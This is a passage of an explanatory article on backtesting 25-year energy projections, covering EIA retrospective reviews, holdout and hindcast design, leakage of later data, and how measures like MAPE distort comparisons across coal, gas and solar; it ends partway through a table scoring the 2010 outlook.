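# Backtesting long-horizon energy forecasts: what historical holdout tests can and cannot show about 25-year projections

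## What it means to backtest a 25-year energy projection

An energy projection is a series of future values computed under stated assumptions, such as US natural gas production for every year to 2050. A backtest checks the method or forecaster behind a projection against years whose outcomes are already known. Modellers run backtests because people have to act on projections before they can see the outcomes. A company deciding this year whether to build a pipeline cannot wait until 2050 to learn whether a projection was accurate, but it can look at how earlier projections, or the same method applied to earlier data, turned out.

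The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the independent statistical agency within the US Department of Energy, publishes the official US projections each year in its Annual Energy Outlook (AEO). It computes them with a large model of US energy markets called the National Energy Modeling System. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) contains 11 projections of US energy to 2050. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, covers the whole world in its World Energy Outlook. Oil companies, the oil exporters' organisation OPEC and several research firms also publish long-range outlooks. Because these outlooks use different units and regional groupings, the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF) converts them to a common basis each year. RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) covers 15 scenarios from eight organisations. Academic modellers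 also publish projections, such as *Renewable Energy Transition in South America* (Magadum, Murgod and colleagues, 2025), which uses machine-learning methods to project that continent's renewable generation to 2050.

These projections inform government and business decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Energy Outlook (AEO)* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, gives examples. The Environmental Protection Agency used the AEO to estimate how many facilities an oil and gas rule would affect, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration used it in writing vehicle standards. Companies cite it to justify investments. Some bills in Congress would have required later analysis to use a particular AEO projection as its baseline.

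### Forecast, projection, scenario, reference case

A forecast is a best estimate of what will happen, while a projection is an estimate of what would happen under certain assumptions, whether or not anyone expects them to hold. EIA publishes both. According to its *Handbook of Energy Modeling Methods* (2024), its monthly forecasts stop at the end of the next calendar year, and the numbers that run to 2050 are projections.

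Projections of electric car use can depend heavily on policy assumptions. In the 2026 AEO, battery cars make up about 40% to 46% of US cars and light trucks on the road in 2050 in the cases that keep the federal tailpipe standards issued in 2024. Without those standards, the same model projects a share of about 18%. If the standards are removed and the 2050 share turns out to be 18%, anyone who read the higher figure as a forecast will have been badly wrong. But that outcome will not have tested the higher projection, which assumed the standards would stay in place.

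A scenario is one of several projections that differ in their assumptions and usually carry no probabilities. The reference case is the central one, and readers tend to take it for a forecast. EIA (2016) wrote that its Reference case was not a prediction of the most likely future. In the 2026 edition, EIA renamed it the "Counterfactual Baseline" because, the agency explained, people kept mistaking it for the agency's preferred or most likely case. EIA did not change how it builds the case.

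The IEA has no central case. Its *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) states that none of the scenarios is a forecast, and sorts them into two types. Exploratory scenarios start from today's policies and follow them forward. Normative scenarios start from a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and work out a route to it. Scoring a normative scenario for accuracy makes little sense, because missing the goal does not show that the route was wrong.

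The two exploratory scenarios in IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) differ in their policy assumptions. For example, Japan's standards require new cars to use about 4 litres per 100 km by 2030, and both scenarios meet that requirement. After 2030, the Current Policies Scenario keeps new cars at 4 litres, while the Stated Policies Scenario assumes the standards keep tightening, so that new cars reach about 3 litres in 2050. No data up to 2025 can settle which is right, because the difference is a guess about what future Japanese governments will do.

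The IEA does not call any of its scenarios a best estimate, but people argue over them as if they were forecasts. The National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), a US group critical of the IEA's recent work, calls the scenarios forecasts throughout *the return of realism in global oil forecasts* and welcomes the Current Policies Scenario as "much-needed realism". Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, says the same scenario assumes that governments everywhere abandon the policies they have planned. Both are arguing about which scenario should be treated as the best estimate.

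Publishers also use the word "reference" differently. Among the scenarios that RFF classes as reference, the IEA's and one from a Japanese institute show world carbon dioxide emissions staying roughly flat to 2050, while those from Equinor, ExxonMobil and Total show them falling 29%. Comparing the track records of two "reference cases" may therefore mean comparing two sets of assumptions.

### Cutoff, horizon and vintage

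Suppose a modeller in 2026 uses data through 2025 to project gas production in 2050. The cutoff is 2025, the last year of data the method may use. The horizon is 25 years, the time from the cutoff to the year being predicted. The vintage is 2026, where a vintage is one edition of a regularly published outlook or dataset, named by its year. Nobody can score this projection until the 2050 data exist, in 2051 at the earliest. The same vintage's value for 2030 can be scored in 2031, but that tests only a five-year horizon.

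A single outlook can have several cutoffs. EIA's 2026 vintage reflects laws in force in December 2025, power plant retirement plans as of October 2025 and an economic model from August 2025. When EIA reviews its past projections, it labels the first projected year zero, so its "H=15" is a horizon of 16 years as defined here.

A 25-year backtest run today needs a cutoff of 2000 or earlier. A reviewer can compare a forecast published at the time with what happened, or a modeller can apply a present-day method using only data available at the cutoff.

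### Retrospective reviews

Digging out the old publications gives a retrospective review, a backtest that scores projections made at the time against what then happened. EIA does this for itself. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares Reference case projections from the vintages since 1994 with outcomes through 2021, for 27 quantities ranging from oil prices to nuclear generation. The usual score is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

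$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|P_i - A_i|}{|A_i|}$$

Here $P_i$ is a projected value, $A_i$ is the actual value for the same year and $n$ is the number of comparisons. EIA gives a hypothetical example in which the actual value for 2010 is 10 and three vintages of the AEO had projected 11, 12 and 13. The absolute errors are 1, 2 and 3, or 10%, 20% and 30% of the actual value, and the mean of these percentages is 20%. Projections of 9, 8 and 7 would also give 20%, so the measure does not show whether the projections were too high or too low. It also becomes very large when the actual value is close to zero.

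The average also hides how far ahead each projection was made. The three vintages in the toy case might date from 2009, 2005 and 1998, in which case the 20% would combine short and long horizons. EIA's headline average error of 9.2% for total US energy consumption likewise pools projections made a year or so ahead with others made more than twenty years ahead. Errors generally grow with the horizon, so it would be a mistake to quote 9.2% as the likely error for 2050. The Congressional Research Service shows this growth with net petroleum imports. All four vintages it plots (1998, 2003, 2008 and 2013) were too high for 2013 to 2017, and the two oldest were much further off.

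A review of this kind tests the model as it stood, the judgement of the people running it, and the inputs they took from elsewhere. EIA buys its economic growth projections from an outside firm, and names those and its oil price assumptions as two main sources of error. Policy assumptions also add to the measured error. The Reference case assumed that tax credits for wind and solar would expire on schedule, but Congress kept extending them, so the wind and solar projections were too low.

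On EIA's own terms, it is unfair to mark the agency down for that error, because it never claimed that the credits would expire. But a retrospective review scores the projection as people use it, so the error counts. People who plan power plants with these numbers bear the error whatever its cause, and the Congressional Research Service points out that few comparable projections of the US energy system exist for them to use instead. Testing whether the model would have been right had the assumptions held would require rerunning the old model with the policies, prices and growth that actually occurred.

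The track record also comes from older versions of the model than the one making the new projection. EIA revises its model constantly, and for 2026 it changed how the model divides up the hours of the year, which raised projected gas use in every case. The oldest editions, from 1994 and 1995, projected only to 2010, so they can never provide a 25-year test.

The newest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), replaces the tables of percentage errors with plots of successive vintages against outcomes. It comes with a data file covering most cases since 2005. Readers who want a MAPE have to compute it themselves, but they can do so separately for each horizon.

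### Holdout tests

The other route, a holdout test, needs no archive of old publications. The modeller picks a cutoff year, fits the method only to data up to that year, and scores its predictions for the later years. This tests the method without involving anyone's judgement in 2000. The modeller's judgement today still affects the test, since whoever picks the method already knows what happened in the later years.

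Magadum and colleagues project that South America will generate about 1,500 terawatt-hours of renewable energy a year by 2050, triple the level of the 2020s. To support this projection, they backtested Prophet, an open-source program that extends trends in a data series, by fitting it to data through 2015 and having it predict 2016 to 2020. The mean absolute percentage error ranged from 8.2% for solar to 12.7% for geothermal. This is a real holdout test, but it covers only five years, while the projection extends more than 25 years past the data.

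Their second method, gradient boosting, was tested differently. It adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and here its only inputs were the year and the country. The team held out 20% of the data at random, which leaves the model with data from years on both sides of most of the gaps. A good score therefore shows that the model can fill gaps in the record, but it is almost no evidence of accuracy in 2050. The model also cannot extend a trend, because a standard model given only a country and a year returns the same value for 2050 as for the last year in its training data.

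Some studies hold out no data. *A new stochastic diffusion process to model and predict electricity production* (2025) reports a MAPE of 7.56% for US gas-fired electricity over 1990 to 2021 and treats anything under 10% as a sign of high accuracy. That score measures fit, and a curve can fit 32 years of data closely and still go in the wrong direction in the 33rd. The paper's other scores are also inconsistent. With 32 values, the root mean square error can be at most about 5.7 times the mean absolute error, but the paper reports 66.1 and 1.72, a ratio of 38.

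*Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) tests its method over the same horizon as its projection. It estimates emissions for the last three months of the year from data through September. To check the method, it repeats the exercise with a 30 September cutoff in each year from 2021 to 2025 and scores the estimates for October to December. Five tests are not many, but each has the same horizon as the real projection. The equivalent for a 25-year projection to 2050 would be five separate 25-year tests, and most energy series are too short for that without heavy overlap between the tests.

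Whether a long holdout period tests a long-horizon forecast depends on what data the model receives during that period. *Forecasting Oil Consumption* (2026) uses annual data from 1965 to 2024, trains on the first 70% of the years and holds out the last 30%, about 18 years. If the model receives each year's actual oil price and the previous year's actual consumption, it makes 18 one-year predictions rather than an 18-year forecast.

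### Ranges, and what a test is a test of

Some projections come with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. A tester can compare that probability with the coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fell inside such intervals.

The range between scenarios shows how a projection changes with its assumptions, and it is not a prediction interval. In the 2026 AEO, US gas production in 2050 ranges from 82 billion cubic feet a day in the Low Oil and Gas Supply case to 174 billion in the High case. EIA produced these cases by lowering or raising its assumptions about wells, undiscovered resources and technical progress by 50%, and it attaches no probability to the range. EIA found that gas production in some past years exceeded even the High case. Anyone who took the range as the limits of what was possible would have been badly wrong,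 but a backtest cannot count this as a failure of coverage, because EIA never stated what the coverage should be.

Most of the 2026 cases put gas production in 2050 at between 133 and 151 billion cubic feet a day, up from 107 billion in 2025. EIA presents these figures as conditional on its assumptions. An investor in a pipeline needs an unconditional claim, that production will probably end up near those levels. A researcher who reaches a similar number by extending a trend is claiming that such trends persist for 25 years. EIA's past record is mostly evidence about the investor's claim, and a holdout test of the trend method is evidence about the researcher's, in each case only at the horizons that someone has scored. When a backtest is offered in support of a number for 2050, it therefore helps to ask which claim about 2050 it tests before looking at the size of the error.

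## Choosing the cutoff year and what the model may know

Keeping later information out of a holdout test is harder than it sounds, because it can enter through the choice of model as well as through the data. For a projection 25 years ahead, a careful test follows these steps:

1. State the quantity, the horizon and what people will use the projection for.
2. Choose the cutoffs, which for a 25-year score can be no later than 2000.
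3. Decide how many years of data before each cutoff the method will use, and apply the same rule at every cutoff.
4. Collect the data as the statistical agency published them at the time, before later corrections.
5. Decide whether the method will receive the actual later values of drivers such as GDP, prices and population, or forecasts of them.
6. Settle the type of model and its settings using only data up to the cutoff. To compare several candidates, run a smaller holdout test inside the training years.
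7. Run the method to the full horizon without feeding in any later outcomes. Do the same for a persistence forecast, which holds the quantity at its last known value.
8. Score each horizon separately and report every cutoff, including the bad ones.

Published tests often depart from these steps, sometimes for good reasons.

### One cutoff or several

With a single cutoff, the score depends heavily on which year the modeller picks. A method that extends recent growth will do badly from a cutoff just before a long recession, but might do well from one five years later. The usual remedy is a rolling-origin test, which repeats the exercise from successive cutoffs. For example, if an annual series runs from 1965 to 2024 and the method needs at least 20 years of data, the first cutoff is 1984 and the last one that leaves 25 years to score is 1999. This gives 16 forecasts of that length, but they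 are far from independent, since the forecasts from 1984 and 1985 share 24 of their 25 years.

*Economic World Model* (2026) applies this design to a macroeconomic model. The researchers made five-year forecasts from every year between 2014 and 2024 and scored them on outcomes from 2020 to 2025. The one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were all within 0.8% of the actual values, but the model was less accurate on the sudden turn of the pandemic. With only a 2023 cutoff, the researchers would have missed this weakness.

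The choice of period can also make a test easier. Fujimori, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Global energy model hindcasting*, ran a global energy model over 1981 to 2010. They chose those years based partly on data availability and partly on the constancy of the model's structure. The period begins just after the two oil shocks of the 1970s, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would perform during another shock.

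Someone judging another forecaster's projection first has to find its cutoff year. Integrated assessment models combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. Modellers calibrate them to observations up to a base year, and everything after that year is projection. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) describes a machine-learning imitation of such models, trained on scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collected for its sixth assessment. The scenario database does not record base years, so the team looked them up in the models' documentation and assumed 2020 where they found none. A reviewer who uses the publication year as the cutoff, or scores the whole published series, may count calibration years as successful forecasts.

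### Training windows and test horizons

With several cutoffs, the modeller must also decide how much history to use at each. An expanding window always starts in the same year, so in the example above the method gets 20 years of data at the 1984 cutoff and 35 at the 1999 cutoff. A fixed-length window moves forward with the cutoff, from 1965–1984 to 1980–1999.

The expanding window provides more data, which helps if the same relationships held throughout. The fixed window drops old data, which helps if those relationships have changed. Oil use grew fast before 1973, and that growth may be a poor guide to later decades. But a short window gives single unusual years a lot of weight. The Economic World Model team recalibrated on the preceding five years from 2020 onward, so the pandemic year makes up a fifth of the data in any window that includes it. The test should use the same kind of window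 as the projection. If a projection for 2050 uses all the data since 1965, an expanding window matches it more closely.

The test horizon should also match the forecast horizon, but short records often prevent this. Ghirri, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Europe's Climate Ambition Under Scrutiny*, used neural networks to project the European Union's carbon dioxide emissions to 2030. In their rolling-origin test, they retrained the model from scratch at each cutoff, which kept out later data, but they scored it only one to three years ahead, and 2030 is six years past their last emissions data. Their indicators run from 2010 to 2023, so holding back six years would have left eight for training.

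Their main conclusion, however, does not require much accuracy. They project emissions of 2.36 billion tonnes in 2030, so actual emissions would have to be 26% below the projection for the EU to meet its target of 1.74 billion. An error of that size over six years is possible, but a test at one to three years provides at least some evidence against it. The same test would provide very little evidence about a projection to 2050.

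### How later knowledge gets into a test

Statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes years later. A modeller who downloads today's data for a test with a 2000 cutoff therefore gets numbers that nobody had in 2000. Suppose a country used 98 units of energy in 1999, and the agency first reported 100 for 2000 but later corrected it to 101. The correction is only 1%, but it raises the latest year's growth from 2.0% to 3.1%. Extending that growth for 25 years gives 215 units instead of 166. Few forecasters would extrapolate from a single year, and a trend fitted to several decades would change much less, but methods that give extra weight to recent years are sensitive to such revisions.

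The solution is to keep old vintages of the data. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes a platform for testing electricity forecasts that archives every version of each series, so that researchers can reconstruct what was available at any past moment. Where no such archive exists, the modeller can only use the revised data, say so, and assume the score is probably slightly better than it should be. For the outcomes used to score the forecast, the latest figures are normally better, unless the agency has since changed its definitions.

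Modellers also let in later knowledge when they choose a model after looking at the test years. Glotin, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) give an unusually clear example in *Prediction is difficult, even when it's about the past*, where they report results from before and after doing so. Their model of home heating in France started from 1984 and ran to 2012. The first version had a MAPE of 1.4% for heating energy per square metre. They then ran 1,920 combinations of uncertain settings and picked the one that best matched the actual figures for 1985 to 2012, which cut the MAPE to 0.5%.

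Only the 1.4% figure is evidence about forecasting, because the settings behind the 0.5% figure were chosen using data from the later years. The selected version was also worse on some outputs that were not used to select it. The error for oil-heated houses rose from 2.7% to 6.7%, and the modelled number of renovated houses, already about a third too low, fell further.

Even the first version contained some later knowledge. It used construction and renovation costs from 2012, adjusted for inflation. The team also supplied the actual number of households and the actual split between houses and flats. In earlier runs the model had calculated these itself and produced too many houses from about 2000 onward. Glotin and colleagues suspect that a 2000 law limiting urban sprawl caused the discrepancy. A forecaster in 1984 could not have known about that law, but supplying the actual split removed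 the error from the score.

Some comparisons with history are not holdout tests. Climate Interactive's *Model Comparison* checks output from En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator, against measured data since 1990. But the developers also use historical data to calibrate the simulator, so a close match partly reflects the calibration.

### Pretrained models and live forecasts

Pretrained forecasting models make it much harder to keep later data out. Developers train these large neural networks on huge collections of series from many fields, and users apply them to a new series without further training. Even if a user gives the model only data up to a 2015 cutoff, its parameters may still reflect what happened from 2016 to 2020 because the developers trained it on data from those years.

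*TS-Arena* separates two forms of this leakage. In direct leakage, the training data include the test series itself, and in indirect leakage they include a related series from the same period. For example, a model might be trained on a city's bus passengers and tested on its metro passengers, which rise and fall together. In energy, a model trained on French electricity demand in 2020 would have information about the pandemic when tested on German demand for that year. All the training data would have to end at the cutoff to prevent this, since removing the German series alone would not help.

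The platform's operators avoid both forms by accepting only forecasts registered before the outcome exists. In each round, they supply the recent history of a set of series, and participants upload forecasts for a fixed horizon. Registration closes before the next value arrives, so participants have at most 15 minutes or an hour, depending on the series. The system calculates the errors once all the values are in, and new rounds keep starting.

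The first published results, for 2025, came from a backtest. The operators entered each pretrained model only from its release date, so Chronos-2, released on 17 October 2025, has no scores before then. This rule keeps the test data out of training, since a model cannot have trained on data from after its release. It does not cover the choice of series, and the operators left out generation from hard coal and natural gas because it is irregular and depends on weather and demand, and the platform does not yet supply data on either to the models.

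Registration works here because the horizons are one to three days, but it cannot help anyone who needs to judge a 25-year forecast now. The release-date rule also helps little with annual data, since a model released in late 2025 will have only one full year of outcomes when the 2026 figures appear. A developer could train a new model only on data up to 2000 and score it on 2001 to 2025. That would cleanly test the training method, but today's models have learned from 25 more years of data, so their accuracy might differ.

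### Actual or forecast drivers

Most energy models take GDP, population and fuel prices as inputs, so a tester has to decide what values to supply for the years after the cutoff. Using the actual values tests the model's structure, meaning whether it predicts energy use correctly when its inputs are correct, while using the forecasts available at the cutoff tests the projection a user would have had at the time.

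Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complained in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely look back at their own work, although doing so can show why a forecast succeeded or failed. Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020), in *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization*, summarise one way to do this, which is to rerun the old model with the drivers that actually occurred. Any error that remains comes from the model's structure, and the error that disappears came from the drivers.

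The split is exact if the tester measures errors as log errors, where the log error is the natural logarithm of the projected value divided by the actual value. Let $P$ be the original projection, $R$ the result of the rerun and $A$ the actual value:

$$\ln\frac{P}{A} = \ln\frac{P}{R} + \ln\frac{R}{A}$$

Suppose a model in 2000 projected energy use of 130 for 2025, the actual figure was 100, and a rerun with the true GDP and prices gives 108. The total log error is 0.262, of which 0.185 (about 70%) comes from errors in the drivers, GDP and prices, and 0.077 from the model's structure. Now suppose the original projection was 101 and the rerun gives 120. The total error is only 0.010, so the model would look excellent without the rerun, but that total consists of a driver error of −0.172 and a structural error of 0.182 that happened to nearly cancel.

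The two parts are harder to separate in practice. Energy prices depend partly on energy use, so a tester who supplies the actual prices also gives the model some information about the outcome. The rerun also needs a working copy of the old model.

Which test matters more depends on the user. A pipeline investor is exposed to the whole error, including the error in projected GDP, because nobody in 2026 knows the GDP of 2050. A ministry comparing a carbon tax with no tax, under the same assumed GDP, should care more about errors in the model's structure. A test that uses the actual values of the drivers usually understates the error the investor faces. Ghirri and colleagues use projected GDP and population in their forecast to 2030, so an equivalent test from an earlier cutoff would need the GDP and population projections available at that time.

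In models that choose investments by minimising cost, the modeller must also decide how many years of future drivers the model can use for each decision. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the options. Under perfect foresight, the model minimises cost over the whole period at once, with every later price and policy as an input. In a test that starts in 1990 with actual prices, the decision to build a power plant in 1995 depends on the fuel price in 2008. A myopic model optimises one investment period at a time. Under limited foresight, which lies in between, the model solves a series of shorter blocks. The myopic version is not exactly right either, because real investors form expectations, but it does not use prices from 13 years in the future.

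Ruiz Manuel and colleagues also warn about distortions near the last modelled year. A model that stops in 2025 counts only a few years of operation for a plant built in 2022. This favours plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines, over wind and solar. They recommend running a model past the year of interest. A backtest scored to 2025 would then need assumed prices for years that have not happened yet.

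### Hindcasts of large energy models

Builders of structural energy models, which represent technologies, fuels and decisions explicitly, call such tests hindcasts. Glotin and colleagues review several, including one in which researchers started the US buildings part of GCAM, a global integrated assessment model, from 1990 and compared its results with data for 1995 to 2010. The model reproduced the growth in residential floor space, but its heating energy per square metre fell more slowly than it did in reality.

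The French model had the same fault. Actual heating energy fell from around 150 kilowatt-hours per square metre in 1990 to around 100 in 2012, but the first version of the model ended at around 120. That 20% error in the final year is hard to reconcile with the reported MAPE of 1.4%, because a gap that widened steadily from 1990 would average about 8% over the whole test. The final-year error is more useful for judging long-horizon forecasts.

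Glotin and colleagues argue that some of their errors would not carry over to projections. The model understated the switch from oil to gas heating, for example, and one likely reason is the expansion of the gas network, which is now nearly complete, so the error should not recur. This is plausible, but a modeller can find an explanation of this kind for almost any error after the fact. The next 28 years will probably also contain something the model leaves out.

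Hindcasts can reveal faults that modellers then fix. One team fed historical supply and demand shocks into GTAP-E, a model of the world economy with detailed energy use, and compared the resulting spread of oil prices with the actual one. Energy demand in the model responded far too strongly to price, and the model did better with newer estimates of that response. But a model calibrated to the same history in different ways can still give different projections. When another team did this with a transport energy model, the projections ranged about 44% to 79% around the best-fit projection.

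Totals can also hide errors. Fujimori and colleagues reproduced global primary energy use well, but Glotin and colleagues point out that the same simulation missed the decline of liquid fuels in European buildings. *Evaluation of integrated assessment model hindcast experiments* uses GCAM's land-use component to argue that global averages can mask a model's weaknesses, and recommends measures that also work region by region.

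The choice of accuracy measure also matters. In *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models*, Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte (2022) compared 24 measures on a model of the electricity sectors of 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019, and they recommend using five together. Three are percentage errors, which capture the direction, average size and typical size of the error. The other two are a logarithmic error and a measure of error in growth. A model can get the average level right and the growth rate wrong, which would matter a great deal in a projection to 2050.

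In *Hindcasting to inform the development of bottom-up electricity system models* (Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2023), the same team used hindcasts to decide whether a model should let demand respond to prices and let technology costs fall with experience. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but once a hindcast has been used to choose a version, that version's score on it is no longer a clean holdout result, as with the 1,920 French runs.

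### A British model, and agreement between projections

Kell and colleagues tested ElecSim, a model of the UK electricity market, over a much shorter period. ElecSim simulates individual generating companies that build power plants based on the prices they expect. The team started it with the plants and company finances of 2013 and ran it to 2018, a period in which coal use fell by about 88%. They chose five years because accuracy falls and outside shocks become more likely as the horizon grows.

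They supplied the actual fuel prices, carbon prices and electricity demand, and removed three large coal plants from the simulation in 2016, the year they closed. An automated search then looked for the expected electricity prices that brought the simulated mix of power sources closest to the real one in 2018, which was also the last year of the test.

The exercise is still informative because the search could adjust only two numbers, the slope and level of the price curve, so it could not have matched just any outcome. The model's errors were smaller than those of a persistence forecast, by 30% for gas and 64% for wind. But persistence is easy to beat while coal is collapsing, and the model's average error for the share of gas was about 9 percentage points. The team also compared ElecSim with the government's 2013 projections, which had a similar error on the switch from coal to gas, although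 the government made them without knowing later fuel prices.

There were no outcomes for 2018 to 2035, so the team compared ElecSim with the government's reference projection. They used the government's fuel and carbon prices and let the search adjust the model to match the projection. This time the search could set a separate price curve for each of 17 years, a nuclear subsidy and two measures of uncertainty, for a total of 37 parameters. The result was close to the government's projection, except that nuclear output jumped in 2033, when a new plant opened, instead of rising gradually.

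This shows that ElecSim can reproduce the government's projection, not that the projection is right. Kell and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the projection could be wrong. They did learn what the projected path would require, including a nuclear subsidy that they call high compared with similar ones. That subsidy is a reason to examine the nuclear part of the projection more closely.

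Modelers often compare one model with another. Kell and colleagues mention two energy models, OSeMOSYS and Temoa, whose developers checked them against an established model on a simple made-up energy system. This can catch programming mistakes. But Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that a model run is not an observation of the real world, and its result may come from a bug or an assumption.

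Ghirri and colleagues use agreement more reasonably. They project that EU emissions will fall 13% from 2024 to 2030, and note that a business-as-usual scenario from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a 16% fall. They take this as support because the two methods are very different. The agreement does make it less likely that the result comes from a mistake peculiar to one method. But both projections leave out major new policies, and if governments adopt such policies, both will overestimate emissions. Many models were wrong together about solar power. Elder and colleagues note that it was largely absent from energy model projections at the turn of the century, and it is now central to planning.

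## Scoring errors across coal, oil, gas, solar and other energy sources

A backtest scores the gaps between old projections and actual outcomes, and the choice of error measure can change which energy source looks hardest to project. For example, the same outlook can look worst on coal by one measure and on gas by another.

EIA's retrospective reviews are useful here because they apply the same measure to fuels, electricity and prices. EIA (2005) dates the reviews to 1996, and at that time they went back to the 1982 outlook. The 2022 edition starts with the 1994 outlook, the first that EIA made with its current modelling system. That edition is also the last with a full table of percentage errors, which EIA dropped in 2026. EIA skipped the 2024 outlook to rework its model (Nystrom 2025, *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook*), so the table describes the model before that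 overhaul.

This is a selection from the 2022 table, in order of MAPE:

| Quantity | MAPE | Share of projections that were too high | Vintages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63.2% | 2007–2022 |
| Hydroelectric generation | 7.4% | 72.8% | 2007–2022 |
| Natural gas consumption | 8.9% | 54.8% | 1994–2022 |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% | 1994–2022 |
| Petroleum and other liquids consumption | 10.5% | 72.5% | 1994–2022 |
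| Crude oil production | 19.4% | 31.6% | 1994–2022 |
| Natural gas generation | 19.8% | 8.1% | 2007–2022 |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16.2% | 2007–2022 |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% | 1994–2022 |
| Price of imported crude oil (constant dollars) | 45.6% | 32.8% | 1994–2022 |
| Solar generation | 46.2% | 19.9% | 2007–2022 |
| Coal generation | 48.8% | 97.8% | 2007–2022 |
| Petroleum net imports | 487.5% | 73.5% | 1994–2022 |

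Each MAPE averages the absolute percentage errors over every pairing of a vintage with a year it projected. Coal generation has 136 such pairings, and EIA's projection was too high in 133 of them. Total energy consumption has 396 pairings.

In the text accompanying the table, EIA mistakenly writes that its projections of gas generation were too high by about 19.8%. Only 11 of the 136 projections were too high, and the signed errors average about −19.5%. Elsewhere in the same review, EIA gives the correct direction.

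Nystrom writes that, with a few exceptions, EIA's old model underestimated lower-carbon energy and overestimated higher-carbon energy. Coal, wind and solar fit this description. Nuclear and hydroelectric generation do not, because EIA's projections for both were too high more often than too low. Gas generation, which EIA nearly always underestimated, does not fit either.

Across the full table, EIA overestimated 20 of 31 measures more often than it underestimated them. The agency cautions that only a formal statistical test could establish bias. Such a test would have to account for the pairings being far from independent. For example, the six outlooks from 2007 to 2012 all overestimated coal generation in 2020, by between 116% and 222%, and together they amount to little more than one independent error.

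### What distorts the percentages

The 487.5% error for petroleum net imports is mostly the result of dividing by a small number. Net imports are the difference between two large flows. If a country uses 20 million barrels of oil a day and produces 19 million, its net imports are 1 million. A projection of 21 million used and 18 million produced is only about 5% off on each, but it implies net imports of 3 million, an error of 200%. US net imports passed through zero when the country became a net exporter in late 2019, and percentage errors can be arbitrarily large when the actual value is near zero.

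EIA did miss that change, and its Reference cases from 1998 to 2018 all projected that the country would be a net importer through 2020. But the rows for liquids consumption (10.5%) and crude production (19.4%) describe the miss better. EIA usually projected too much consumption and too little production, and both errors raise projected net imports.

Hyndman and Koehler showed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) that the usual measures can become infinite or undefined in quite ordinary situations. A milder version of this problem affects any series with some low values. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives an example from bicycle hire in Seoul, where an error of about 14 bicycles may be minor at busy times, but periods with few riders dominate the percentage score.

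US coal generation has the same problem. It fell from 1,991 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006 to 773 billion in 2020, so an error of 1,000 billion is 50% of the 2006 figure and 129% of the 2020 figure. One remedy is the weighted MAPE, which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the actual values. For coal generation it is about 40%, compared with a plain MAPE of 48.8%.

Percentage errors also don't reflect the size of a source. Solar and coal generation have almost the same MAPE, but EIA missed solar by 38 billion kilowatt-hours on average and coal by 513 billion. The solar error equals about a third of US solar output in 2021 but only 2.4% of gas-fired output. EIA attributes the high percentage errors for wind and especially solar largely to their small size, and says poor data on small solar systems before 2014 also contributed to the solar errors.

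That explanation is reasonable for the past, but it gives little reassurance about 2050. If solar output grew to match what gas plants generated in 2021, a 46% error would be about 730 billion kilowatt-hours, more than the average error for coal. For a source that people expect to grow a lot, the percentage error may be the better guide to future errors, even though the error in kilowatt-hours is still small.

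A projection that is too low can miss by at most 100%, the error of a projection of zero, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) raised this in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*. MAPE therefore penalizes EIA's projections of coal generation, which were almost always too high, more heavily than its projections of solar and wind, which were mostly too low.

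The ceiling also affects the choice between methods. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, illustrates this with a die. The average roll is 3.5, and always forecasting 3.5 gives a long-run MAPE of 71%. Always forecasting 2 gives a MAPE of 52%. The forecast of 2 is biased, but its error never exceeds 100%, whereas a forecast of 3.5 is off by 250% whenever the die shows a one.

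Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, states that people who use MAPE to choose between methods systematically pick those whose predictions are too low. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* extends the argument to two large families of unit-free measures and finds that they can reward forecasters for aiming too low or too high. An energy modeller who picks the trend method with the lowest MAPE will therefore tend to pick one that projects slow growth. The effect is small when errors are around 5%, but it matters at long horizons, where projections can be wrong by a factor of two.

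The rows of EIA's table cover different horizons. The generation rows start with the 2007 outlook, so their horizons reach 16 years and average 6. Total energy consumption starts with the 1994 outlook, so its horizons reach 24 years and average 9. These shorter horizons make the generation rows look better than they should next to the others. Scoring total energy consumption only on the outlooks since 2007 lowers its MAPE from 9.2% to 4.8%, not far from the 3.9% for nuclear generation.

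### One outlook scored in several ways

The 2010 outlook alone shows how much the choice of measure matters. It had data through 2008, so its figures for 2018 are ten-year projections. Amounts are in billions of kilowatt-hours.

| Source | Actual 2008 | Projected for 2018 | Actual 2018 | Error | Percentage error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1,985.8 | 2,071.2 | 1,149.5 | +921.7 | +80% | +0.59 |
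| Natural gas | 883.0 | 735.3 | 1,469.1 | −733.8 | −50% | −0.69 |
| Nuclear | 806 | 861 | 807 | +54 | +7% | +0.06 |

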